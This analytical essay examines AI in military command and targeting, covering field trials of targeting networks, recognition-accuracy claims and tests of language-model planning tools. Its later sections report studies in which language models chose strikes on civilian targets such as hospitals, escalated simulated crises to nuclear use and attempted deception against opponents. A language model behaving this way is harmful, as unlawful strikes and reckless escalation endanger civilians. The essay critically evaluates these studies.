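In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that relying more on AI will make people more important in war. In their 2020 essay, they reason that machine learning makes prediction cheaper. They use "prediction" in the statistical sense of filling in missing information from available data, such as inferring that a vehicle is probably a howitzer. A decision also requires judgement about how good or bad each possible outcome would be. Cheaper predictions therefore increase the demand for people who can judge what to do about them, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

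Let *p* be the probability that the vehicle is a howitzer, *B* the benefit of destroying a howitzer, and *C* the harm of hitting a farmer by mistake. On these terms, the attack is worth making only if *p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*). If the commander thinks *C* is nine times *B*, *p* must be above 90%, and if she thinks they are equal, it must be above 50%. The software can use the drone video to estimate *p*, but not *B* or *C*. The legal duties of distinction and precaution apply however large *B* is.

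Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to do best in supply and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. They expect people to keep the advantage in strategy and command, where information is poor and goals are disputed. They favour people working with machines in intelligence and planning, where data are plentiful but the judgements are difficult. Targeting can be especially risky because the goal may be clear while the data are poor. A machine ordered to destroy howitzers will attack a tractor if it mistakes the tractor for a howitzer.

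Prediction and judgement are hard to keep apart in practice. According to an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, the line between them is likely to blur as people come to depend on AI. For example, an engineer may set the software to flag every vehicle that is at least 70% likely to be a howitzer. He has then made a judgement about *B* and *C*, perhaps without realising it, and the fires officer sees only the flag.

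Armies also won't necessarily make room for human judgement because it has become more valuable. Vestner says human judgement might decide wars once both sides have good prediction software, but adds that this presumes meaningful human involvement. An officer with half a minute for each target may have little chance to use even excellent judgement.

### Bigger or smaller staffs

In *AI, Automation, and War*, King (2025) also thinks that AI will not replace commanders. He bases this on how armed forces have used AI over the past decade and, according to StrategyPage's review, looks only about five years ahead. In the review's account, software can list probable targets and suitable weapons, but a commander still has to judge the political consequences of a strike, negotiate with diplomats and persuade superiors. Autonomous machines also need a large, experienced bureaucracy to support them.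 Another review of the book, *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), says that armed forces have begun to bring civilian technologists into their command centres, and on this view the staff's work grows as AI spreads.

King's argument is strongest for generals, whose work includes negotiating with diplomats. A fires officer approving one strike on a farm doesn't do that, so his argument doesn't show that armies will keep requiring her approval.

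In *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) call for smaller staffs. They argue that the roughly 200-year-old American staff system is too slow for war with AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps by themselves. In *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (The Conversation, 2025), Jensen warns that armies will otherwise keep adding people to solve increasingly complex problems. Headquarters have already grown to handle more information, and he thinks the extra people now bring diminishing returns and make coordination harder.

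The disagreement is partly about different kinds of work. Software that drafts a supply estimate in minutes can free the officers who used to write it, but the 21 target reviewers are new posts, needed because the network finds so many targets. If an army counts the officers freed but leaves out the reviewers, its headquarters will be smaller because it does less checking of targets.

### Central control or mission command

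Simonetti and Tripodi fear that networks could end mission command. Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century Prussian general who helped develop it, gave subordinates freedom because a commander couldn't direct a vast battlefield in detail. A modern general can watch much of the battlefield live. Simonetti and Tripodi worry that commanders will stop coaching their subordinates and start directing every move, and that political leaders will bypass their military staffs. Matei and Reed's proposal to condense reports on the way up partly addresses this, since a general who gets a summary sees fewer details to interfere with.

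Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that the outcome depends on whether someone can specify the judgement in advance. They compare it to medicine, where a system's designers can choose the treatment if a diagnosis leads to one clear option, leaving individual doctors little to add. But diabetes and depression need different treatment in different patients, so each patient's doctor has to decide. Likewise, a general can write one rule for incoming rockets, but a rule for vehicles parked beside farmhouses will be unsuitable in some cases.

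A general's attention is also limited. With 1,500 targets a day, she would have only 58 seconds for each, even if she never slept. She can't direct that many strikes individually, so she would have to centralise control through the software's settings, by choosing which targets come first and how high the system's confidence score must be before it flags one. A single change to those settings could affect hundreds of strikes, and the captains below her might not know she had made it.

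*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* recommends that commanders deliberately vary how much they centralise. That is sensible, but switching back to mission command is harder than leaving it. Captains learn to decide for themselves by doing it often, so if headquarters has chosen their targets for months, they will be out of practice when jamming cuts them off.

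## Field trials of engagement networks

After recent field trials, American officers have said that a network should handle 1,500 targets a day and that target-recognition software identifies vehicles correctly 98–99% of the time. The calculations above used similar numbers. But the trials have mostly measured time. The 1,500 is a goal, and the 98–99% figure was given without the details needed to judge how well the software would work over farmland.

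### From detection to damage assessment

An engagement network starts with a sensor, such as a drone camera, a radar or a satellite. Target-recognition software trained on labelled pictures of vehicles then searches the images and marks similar objects, giving each a label and a confidence score. Only objects that score above a set threshold go on to the next step. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of real targets the software misses, such as howitzers, but increases the number of other vehicles it wrongly flags, such as tractors.

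The network then merges duplicate reports. One howitzer may appear in drone video, a satellite image and a radar record of gunfire, so software compares the reports' positions, times and labels and treats close matches as one object. If it misses a duplicate, several units may fire at the same gun. Vice Admiral Michael Boyle warned of this "double targeting or triple targeting" in Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment* (2024). The software may also merge reports of different objects, for example by attaching the radar record of a real gun to a tractor parked nearby, which would raise the tractor's score.

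Software ranks the remaining objects by the commander's priorities and by how soon each is likely to move. To pair a target with a weapon, it rules out guns that are out of range or short of shells and compares the rest on speed and precision. This requires up-to-date information from the guns. At the 2026 Dynamic Front exercise, units shared their locations and ammunition status in real time, according to Stars and Stripes' *NATO artillery exercise tests cross-border “kill chain” across Europe* (2026). The network may also help confirm a target first. In an example from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, it alerts a commander that a drone is close enough to check a reported tank, then proposes a weapon once the drone has confirmed the tank's position.

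Before the strike, the network compares the target's position with a map of friendly troops, aircraft and restricted areas such as hospitals. If a patrol's radio has been silent for twenty minutes, the map still shows the patrol's last reported position, even if it has since walked up to the farm. After this check, an officer approves the strike, the network sends firing data to the gun, and new images show what the shells hit.

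Armies have automated some of these steps more than others. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the Pentagon's main software for this work, the Maven Smart System. The system highlights objects in images for analysts to review, then passes each proposed strike to the officers who choose targets, to the firing unit and back to analysts who judge the damage. Software does much of the searching and most of the relaying, while people choose and approve targets. Britain's ASGARD network also ranks targets and suggests weapons for them, according to the defence publisher Janes.

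### When the enemy jams the links

Every handover needs communications, which an enemy will try to jam. In *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, Jack Watling argues that no single network can do everything an army needs. He proposes that small units share their positions over radios that relay one another's messages, which takes little bandwidth but must be very dependable. A separate fire-control network, or "kill web", would carry large amounts of sensor data quickly over any kind of link available. Headquarters would send orders and collect reports through a satellite-linked "combat cloud", where some delay does little harm.

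Watling expects constant disruption, so he wants the system to lose functions gradually and predictably. The fire-control network would use a priority list to decide which data to send first. In the farm strike, jamming might cut off the drone's video but still let through a short message with a label, a score and a grid reference. The network would still function, but the fires officer would have to approve the strike without seeing the vehicles. If her commander wanted her to be able to check the target, he would have to give a still picture high priority or forbid such strikes when the video fails.

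Watling thinks it would usually not be viable to keep a human in the loop, or for staff to understand how the AI reached its output. People would supervise from on the loop and judge the tools by their results. To do that, they need to find out what the results were, including how many of the burning objects were tractors, and jamming also makes it harder to find out.

EIN Presswire's *LANPAC 2026* (2026) reports that Major General Denise McPhail, who heads the US Army's network command, has suggested building a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the network in which commanders could look for likely outages. The copy could show which links are most likely to fail, but not whether officers would make good decisions after a failure.

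### 1,500 targets a day

The exercise Dynamic Front 26 ran from 26 January to 13 February 2026, according to Multinational Corps South-East's *Dynamic Front 26*. Soldiers from 23 NATO nations worked at nine training areas in five countries. The news site Dagens reports that nearly 2,000 American and nearly 4,000 allied troops took part.

The 1,500 figure comes from a press call on 12 February, transcribed in *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter* (Wright, 2026). Brigadier General Stephen Carpenter, whose command led the exercise, said his forces must be able to develop, track and pass on at least 1,500 targets every 24 hours. When a reporter asked where his numbers came from, Carpenter said the 600 to 1,200 incoming missiles and drones he plans for each day reflect what Russia has done in Ukraine. He described the 1,500 targets as a goal, chosen because he wants NATO to dominate an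 enemy, not merely match it.

Passing on a target is also different from destroying it, although the headline of Defense One's *US-NATO exercise rehearses taking out 1,500 targets a day* (2026) suggests that troops practised destroying targets. Defense Daily reports that the exercise processed thousands of simulated threats and targets a day. This is a real test of how much data the network can carry, but a poor test of recognition, because a simulated howitzer can enter the system as a clean data record without any software finding it under trees.

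The clearest result the officers reported was that troops connected six national networks in a sixth of the time earlier exercises had taken. Colonel Jeff Fuller, the command's operations chief, credited practice in the months beforehand.

Colonel Jeff Pickler, Carpenter's deputy, said his team was building its own software to process the targets and that it was still in beta. His goal is for the software to agree with a room of analysts on 90–95% of targets. Agreement is different from accuracy, since the software and the analysts may make the same mistakes. If the analysts are right about 90% of targets and the software agrees with them on 95%, the software could be right about anywhere from 85% to 95%.

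At 1,500 targets a day, a disagreement rate of 5–10% would mean 75 to 150 disputed targets. People still check the software's work at several steps, so they can notice these disagreements. Pickler intends to fully automate many of the processes by next year's exercise. After that, it's possible that nobody will compare the two answers unless the command keeps some analysts to do so.

### Hours into minutes

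At African Lion 2026, a US-led exercise in Morocco, staff in Agadir used Maven to direct artillery hundreds of miles away. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero said in CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) that his team took three minutes to make a decision that five years ago "might have taken two or three hours". The three minutes come from a single drill, and the two or three hours are his estimate. The person who approved the target and ordered the strike spent at most three minutes on it, and probably much less.

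The British Army tested a prototype of ASGARD in Estonia in May 2025, during an exercise with more than 3,000 British soldiers. According to Calibre Defence's *Project ASGARD*, the prototype connected existing command software to Anduril's Lattice, which moves data between sensors and weapons, and to Helsing's Altra, which runs on the drones. Software on a drone can help against jamming because the drone can send a short report instead of video.

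A senior officer told Janes that the targeting process used to take "hours or even days" and now takes "seconds or minutes". General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the army, said in a British Army statement, "What took hours, now takes minutes". These are impressions more than measurements, since they could describe a sixtyfold speedup (an hour to a minute) or an 86,400-fold one (a day to a second). Walker also said that ASGARD helps to double the army's lethality. Breaking Defense reports that the army wants to triple lethality by 2030 and eventually increase it tenfold. Lethality could mean targets hit per day, per soldier or per shell, and a network might double one of these without changing the others.

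The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps has been developing Maven in its Scarlet Dragon exercises since 2020. Each exercise starts with simulations and ends with units firing live ammunition at practice targets. In August 2024, General John Cogbill of the corps said that passing a target through the system took less than a minute, according to C4ISRNET.

Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven in exercises matched the performance of the American targeting cell in the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. The Iraq cell worked against a real enemy, however, and practice targets don't hide among civilians. The saving in labour would be very large even if it shrank a good deal in combat. Army leaders now hope that firing units can make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared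 this work and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

The most thorough data collection took place at Project Convergence, the US Army's series of technology experiments. More than 300 analysts and data collectors worked at the 2021 event, using system logs and direct observation. In CSIS's *Project Convergence*, the transcript of a public discussion, Lieutenant General James Richardson said that soldiers at the National Training Center take about 14 minutes on average from seeing an enemy to putting rounds on the target, and that the Army had cut this to "seconds". The 14-minute average comes from ordinary training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the software from the experiment's other differences. A long-range shell can spend most of a minute in the air, so the "seconds" probably cover the handover of data and not the whole strike.

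At the 2024 event, the Army adviser Alex Miller told Defense One that data now reached weapons crews about a hundred times faster than at the first Project Convergence. He credited part of this to simpler procedures. Soldiers had stopped over-classifying information, so they could send it to allies without routing it through another person, a change that requires no AI. Defense One also reports that some Russian artillery crews in Ukraine, even without an advanced network, can target a position within three minutes of spotting it, which is about as fast as the drill in Morocco.

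### The US Army's new command network

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) has had the longest run of recent tests. Anduril leads the companies equipping the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado, and Lockheed Martin leads those working with the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. The 4th fired howitzers in the first event of the Ivy Sting series on 16 September 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025).

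The tests grew quickly. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) describes how the whole 4th Division practised under cyber and electromagnetic attack in May 2026. The same month, the 25th connected sensors and weapons across Hawaii, the US mainland and the Philippines. In July the 4th took its prototype to the California desert to face a force playing the enemy.

After the July test, the Army declared NGC2 ready for more units. Its announcement, U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), says the system shortened the kill chain but gives no times. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, called the system "functional but not optimized".

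The more impressive numbers come from Striveworks (2026), an AI company that is a supplier for NGC2. It claims to have made target processing 21 times faster and intelligence coordination more than 40 times faster, but doesn't explain how it measured either. In November, Osborn (2026) wrote that the sequence from identification to attack now happens in "milliseconds". A message can cross a network in that time, but the full sequence must take longer because it includes getting a shell to a howitzer.

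*Army Modernization* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, gives a less favorable picture, based on an Army evaluation of an Ivy Sting event in January and February 2026. The Army's testers found the communications links resilient but "not stressed to the fullest capacity". They left tests of degraded connections and a review of the system's vulnerabilities for later events. The exercises in May and July may have filled some of these gaps, but the Army didn't report in its announcements how often links failed or what soldiers did when that happened.

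The Army requested about $3.3 billion for NGC2 in fiscal 2026 and tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO found that the Army had no detailed schedule for this and no estimate of the lifetime cost.

### The 2025 security memo

On 5 September 2025, eleven days before the howitzers fired in Colorado, the Army technology official Gabriele Chiulli signed a memo about an early version of NGC2. Chiulli wrote that it had "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls" and that people seemed to be rushing to add features without real oversight, according to Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) reported that Chiulli also wrote that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because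 of the likelihood that an enemy would gain lasting, undetectable access. Particle.news' summary, *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, adds that any authorised user could reach all the data and that the system kept no record of what users did.

Flaws like these could send shells to the wrong place. An intruder might change a target's coordinates or a friendly patrol's position on the map. The fires officer would see the altered data and have no reason to doubt them. Without activity logs, investigators might never find out who made the change.

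According to Collins (2025), the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the service had worked with the developer to find and reduce the risks. Particle.news reports that most problems took days or weeks to resolve and that one application still needed work. Anduril told Reuters that the findings were outdated, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. All these assurances come from organisations responsible for the system. The organisations may well be right about the flaws in the memo, but the Army's testers were still planning their vulnerability review months later.

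### 98–99% recognition

General John Murray, then head of the command that ran Project Convergence, made the boldest claim about accuracy. He recalled that a young soldier who identified 80% of 30 flashcards correctly could take the gunner's seat in an armoured vehicle. Osborn's *Warfare in 2035 will bring a “hyperactive battlefield”* quotes him as saying that algorithms at Project Convergence, by comparison, were "routinely getting 99 percent to 98 percent correct".

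In his remarks, Murray didn't say what the images were, how many there were, or what the distance, light and weather were. According to Warrior Maven, the first Project Convergence took place at Yuma Proving Ground in the Arizona desert, where a tank is easier to see than it would be in an Estonian forest. The score would also overstate the software's performance if engineers tested it on images similar to its training images.

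The comparison with soldiers also has problems. The 80% was a pass mark, and experienced gunners may do much better. Vehicle-recognition flashcards also always show a military vehicle, while drone video mostly shows fields, sheds and cars. Software could name 98% of armoured vehicles correctly and still flag many tractors, as in the farmland calculation above. Murray gave no false-positive rate. A fair comparison would test soldiers and software on the same drone video and count the misses and false positives of each.

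Later trials have added little to this. The US Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors and communications, has tested recognition software for drones with an operational unit. The center trains the software on images from varied environments so it can find camouflaged vehicles. ExecutiveGov reports plans for a live flight test at Yuma but gives no accuracy figure.

At Scarlet Dragon, soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse when the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it quickly. This is encouraging, although Probasco doesn't report how much worse the algorithm did. A unit in combat would have fewer chances to notice the problem, because it often couldn't inspect what it had hit.

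An enemy can also deceive the software. US Marines once got past an experimental system for detecting people by hiding behind a tree or under a cardboard box, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Newer software may detect a person under a box. But an enemy can also buy decoy drones to draw fire, as Carpenter's command wants to do. Each decoy mistaken for a real target would waste a shell and some of a reviewer's time.

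### Why trials rarely count wrong targets

Time is easy to measure because the network's logs record when each message arrives. Counting wrong targets requires knowing what every object in the area was, including those the software ignored. Trial organisers could arrange this by placing tractors, wrecks, decoys and friendly vehicles among the targets and keeping their positions secret from the troops. That takes more work than setting out practice targets and is more likely to produce an embarrassing result.

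Live trials are also too small to reveal rare mistakes. Anduril claimed 26 live howitzer missions at Fort Carson, according to Reuters. Suppose all 26 were aimed at the right target. A system that chose the wrong target 11% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of that result. To rule out an error rate of 1% with the same confidence, the division would need about 300 missions without a mistake. Recorded video could supply that many cases cheaply, if it included the kinds of objects the software misidentifies.

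Armies also tend to measure what they are trying to improve. Probasco writes that General Michael Kurilla, who championed Maven at the XVIII Airborne Corps, judged its developers by the efficiency of targeting. Dan Driscoll, then Army secretary, said at the end of the July test that the side that can sense, process and strike fastest wins. By that standard, a three-minute strike on a tractor counts as much as one on a howitzer, and the mistake is found only when someone inspects the wreck.

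Some accuracy figures probably exist but remain secret. Probasco leaves out details of Maven because it is in operational use. An army has good reason to hide which vehicles its software confuses and in what weather, because an enemy could exploit that. But it could report what share of the strikes approved in an exercise went to the wrong object, alongside the times it already publishes, without revealing much.

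## Tests of software that drafts battle plans

Unlike most trials of engagement networks, tests of planning software have measured how often the output is wrong. In the best-known result, from a US Air Force experiment in 2025, 97% of the best software's plans were workable, compared with 48% of people's. A few months earlier, other software in the same series of experiments had proposed weapons that wouldn't have worked in the weather. It is fairly clear by now that a program can draft a plausible plan in seconds, but much less clear whether a busy staff would notice a bad one.

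### How COA-GPT works

COA-GPT is an experimental planning aid from the US Army Research Laboratory. It is built on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write more of it. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes the first version, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers put all the extra military knowledge into the prompt, the instructions the model receives before it answers, and did not retrain the model for war.

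The prompt gives the model the role of a commander's assistant and lists the orders it may issue. The two main orders are to move a unit to a point, fighting whatever it meets on the way, and to attack a particular enemy unit. The doctrine is only a few sentences long and names the forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, and the basic offensive and defensive tasks.

A planner then adds the mission, the terrain and the forces. In the 2024 test, the mission was to cross a river from west to east, destroy the enemy and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. The terrain description gave the coordinates of four bridges. The list of forces gave the type and exact position of every unit on both sides. One version of the program also received a satellite image with the units marked on it.

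The model names the plan, explains it briefly and writes one order for each friendly unit. Other software draws the orders as arrows on a map. The planner can type corrections in ordinary English, and the model then redrafts the plan. In the test, the first correction was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second was to leave only the scouts at one bridge and send the other ground units in two groups against the enemy's artillery. The model followed both corrections.

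Planners may not always have to type their instructions. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper from the same laboratory, describes possible interfaces that would let them sketch on a board, move units around a virtual sandbox, or highlight part of a plan and say "fix that".

### The 2024 results

Goecks and Waytowich scored the plans in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game that the laboratory had modified so that its units behaved roughly like tanks, infantry and helicopters. Sixteen friendly units attacked seventeen enemy units. A plan earned 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed or driven back across. Losing six units while destroying six therefore had no net effect on the score.

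The researchers generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times. Even without corrections, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI programs, one of which had practised on 112,000 simulated battles. The two corrections raised the scores further. The best version scored 3.4% lower than a human expert.

The expert steered his units with a mouse and keyboard throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start and couldn't change it. Goecks and Waytowich think this restriction may be why COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods. Coming within 3.4% of the expert under that restriction is impressive. But the expert was playing a game, and no staff wrote a plan under the same restriction, so the result doesn't show how COA-GPT compares with human planners.

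The effective sample is also smaller than fifty runs, because StarCraft II plays out much the same way each time and the runs mostly repeat five plans. The researchers applied the same two corrections to every plan, so the test shows that the model can follow a good correction, but not that a planner would think of one.

### COA-GPT in the desert, July 2026

COA-GPT returned in July 2026 at Project Convergence Capstone 6, at Fort Irwin, California. Leaders at several levels of command can now direct it by sketching on a shared map, and researchers can swap in newer AI models without rebuilding the system, according to an announcement on DVIDS, the US military's media service. The stated aim is to cut planning "from days or hours to seconds".

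The announcement contains no times, scores or error counts from the exercise. It lists what the laboratory wants to study next, including how generative AI changes the work of a planning staff and which skills planners will need. Those questions are more relevant to human control than speed is, and the software could already draft plans quickly in 2024.

### People against software in Las Vegas

The Air Force has published more useful numbers from its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. It held three of these experiments in 2025, in which software teams quickly built planning tools and military crews worked on the same kind of problem. After the first, in April, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

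DASH 2, that summer, focused on choosing the best weapon for a given target, as the fires officer does in the farm strike. DASH 3, in September, involved American, Canadian and British crews and a wider range of problems, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a Navy ship that had lost power.

| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken by people | 16 minutes for 3 plans | about 19 minutes |
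| Time taken by software | about 8 seconds for 10 plans | under a minute |
| People's plans judged workable | "on par" with the software's | 48% |
| Software's plans judged workable | 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool |

The official release on DASH 2, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". But Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind the experiments, told reporters that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example, in which the software assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target in cloudy weather.

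Both accounts could be true if the people also made plenty of mistakes. But the infrared example is worrying because such a plan looks normal. The weapon is in range and suits the target, so only someone who knows how the sensor works and has checked the forecast will object. Claude blamed the two-week limit for building the tools, which left the programmers too little time for checks. Henley reports that changing one algorithm would have raised a tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

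The volume of output makes checking harder. Two of the tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A 30% fault rate would mean 1,800 faulty solutions in 6,000, and an officer who spent a minute on each solution would need 100 hours to check all 6,000. In practice, she would look at the few that the software ranked highest.

In DASH 3 the software appeared to perform far better than human crews, but the figures, from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, compare the best tool with typical human performance and leave out the other tools' scores. Comparing the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew, would be fairer.

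Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, described its other limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). He had chosen problems outside the crews' normal training and put the crews under time pressure. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar material, and people forgot parts of it when making decisions. The company with the 97% tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could use them, so the 97% is partly due to the people who prepared the data.

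DASH 3 also doesn't show that anyone had fixed the problem with the clouds. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so the organisers announced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. This was an impression, not a score, but it suggests that a plan could count as workable and still need improvement. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting options was one of 13 steps to an executable plan.

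The Air Force combined several tools in a larger experiment in May 2026. Ohlund told DefenseScoop afterwards that the early data again showed much faster decisions, though the analysis wasn't finished. In September, Edwards (2026) reported on another round in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*.

### From air problems to ground plans

Air Force officials think their results apply to armies. An official called the software from the May experiment "directly translatable" to the Army, Navy and Marine Corps, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. After the September round, the Air Force said that the basic challenges of command are the same on land, at sea, in the air and in space.

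This is most plausible for matching weapons to targets. A howitzer has a range, a stock of shells and a time of flight, much as an aircraft has fuel and missiles, and software can check all of these against a table. It is less plausible for a brigade's plan, which depends on much that isn't in any table. Hundreds of vehicles have to share a few roads, a bridge may not hold a tank, and a captain who finds a ford blocked will change the plan without asking.

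The two services also use "course of action" for different things. In DASH it meant a solution to one problem, which a crew could work out in 19 minutes, while army staffs use it for a plan for a whole operation, with the moves of several battalions over a day or more. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) criticizes most research on such software for ignoring the step-by-step procedure that military planners follow. The Army's staff-college trial covered only one part of that procedure, mission analysis. A proper ground test would take several brigade staffs through the whole process, half of them with the software, and then have an experienced team fight against each plan.

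### Would the model choose a lawful target?

A workable plan can still be illegal. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three commercial models for this risk (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1). In each simulation, six copies of one model played six unnamed countries in an air war. On each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen were diplomacy and other measures short of a strike, and fifteen were strikes, with five each on military targets, civilian targets and "dual-use" targets such as railway stations and power plants, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

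Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model and counted how many included at least one strike on a civilian target.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | about 17% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | about 67% | 3.47 |

Six countries with three actions each over 14 turns can take 252 actions. Random choices would have included about 42 civilian strikes, so all three models mostly avoided them. But the list named the targets, including a refugee camp and a hospital, so they were clearly not military, and an officer who recommended bombing a hospital even once would lose her job.

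Drinkall also gave each type of strike a rough casualty figure based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average figure for strikes on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. If the same rise occurs in planning software, a short test will make a model look safer than it would be after days of use.

Drinkall tested for regional bias by setting the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Region had no clear effect on civilian strikes. Gemini chose more dual-use strikes in the Middle East and Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea, and Llama chose more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea, but most other differences were too small to distinguish from chance. With only ten simulations per model in each region, the study could easily have missed a modest bias.

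The rates shouldn't be treated as predictions. Drinkall acknowledges that listing so many strikes may have encouraged the models to attack, and that the study has no human players for comparison. The models were also running countries, a very different task from helping a brigade cross a river. The differences between models are more useful, because they suggest that replacing the model in a planning tool may change how often the tool proposes an unlawful attack. An army should therefore repeat its tests after each replacement. All three models are now old. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests more recent ones in military scenarios designed to reveal where they fail to account for international law.

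### War games with and without people

Other researchers have used war games to test how readily models escalate a conflict. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early study in which all five models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons. It also covers a test of seven models on 400 diplomatic and military scenarios, in which a small version of Llama 3.1 escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither result shows whether people would have done better.

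In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national-security experts play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models play the same roles. The models and experts broadly agreed on strategy but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When a model simulated a discussion among the players, it was far too harmonious. Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Recent work such as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) still cites the study.

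That last finding matters for planning because, when a staff war-games a plan, one officer plays the enemy and tries to defeat it. If a language model plays every part and its characters tend to agree, the plan will survive more easily than it should.

Newer models are better at this kind of game. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put models including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 through simulated nuclear crises and found that they anticipated their opponents' moves, attempted deception and adapted. Claude Sonnet 4 was patient in open-ended games but vulnerable to nuclear gambles driven by a deadline. GPT-5.2 tried to limit its targets even while escalating to strategic nuclear war. The effect of deadlines should concern armies, which want planning software mainly for when time is short. But a nuclear crisis is very different from a river crossing, so researchers would have to test whether the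 same effect appears in ordinary battle plans.

### How a draft narrows the choice

A commander can reject every plan that the software drafts, but she will probably start from them. McDowell and colleagues illustrate this, apparently unintentionally, in a story about a future major whose unit comes under rocket fire. His software offers three plans, ranked by expected success. He studies the top two and picks one, and the story doesn't mention him considering any plan beyond those three.

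Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn that the way a decision aid frames a problem can weaken people's judgement of it. In planning, the software's drafts frame the problem. If it offers three drafts and all of them cross the river, the staff will discuss where to cross and may never suggest waiting a day for the enemy to run out of shells. This isn't quite automation bias, since each draft may be sound and the fault is that they all leave out an option.

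Ohlund expects the opposite. He argues that machines keep more options open because they explore many more routes and combinations than people can. He may be right about the number, but 300 solutions that differ only in which aircraft carries which missile amount to one option for a commander. COA-GPT's prompt requires plans that differ significantly from one another, but the model itself explains in each plan's summary how that plan differs, and it can write a convincing explanation for a trivial difference.

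Corrections may also narrow the range of plans. In the 2024 test, the scores became less spread out after each correction. Goecks and Waytowich attribute the spread to differences between the plans, so the corrected plans were probably more alike. That is good if the correction is right. But if every brigade uses the same model and its officers learn the same corrections, an enemy who obtains a copy of the model could guess much of what the brigades will do.

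An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would choose a problem with a good solution that the software never proposes, such as waiting a day. Some staffs would plan without the software, some would start from its drafts, and some would write down their own ideas before seeing the drafts. If 60% of the unaided staffs thought of waiting but only 20% of those who started from the drafts did, the software would have kept many commanders from seeing their best option. If the third group did as well as the first, staffs could avoid the problem by spending perhaps half an hour writing down their own ideas first. The experiment should also include a problem where the software finds a solution that people usually miss, because there the drafts may give commanders more options.

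### Enemies, data and tired staffs

The enemy in COA-GPT's test stood at the river crossings and fired at whatever came into range, while its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. A real enemy might let half the force cross and then destroy the bridges. For now, a high score mostly shows that a plan works against an enemy that doesn't react to it. Goecks and Waytowich want to replace this enemy with one that has its own intentions.

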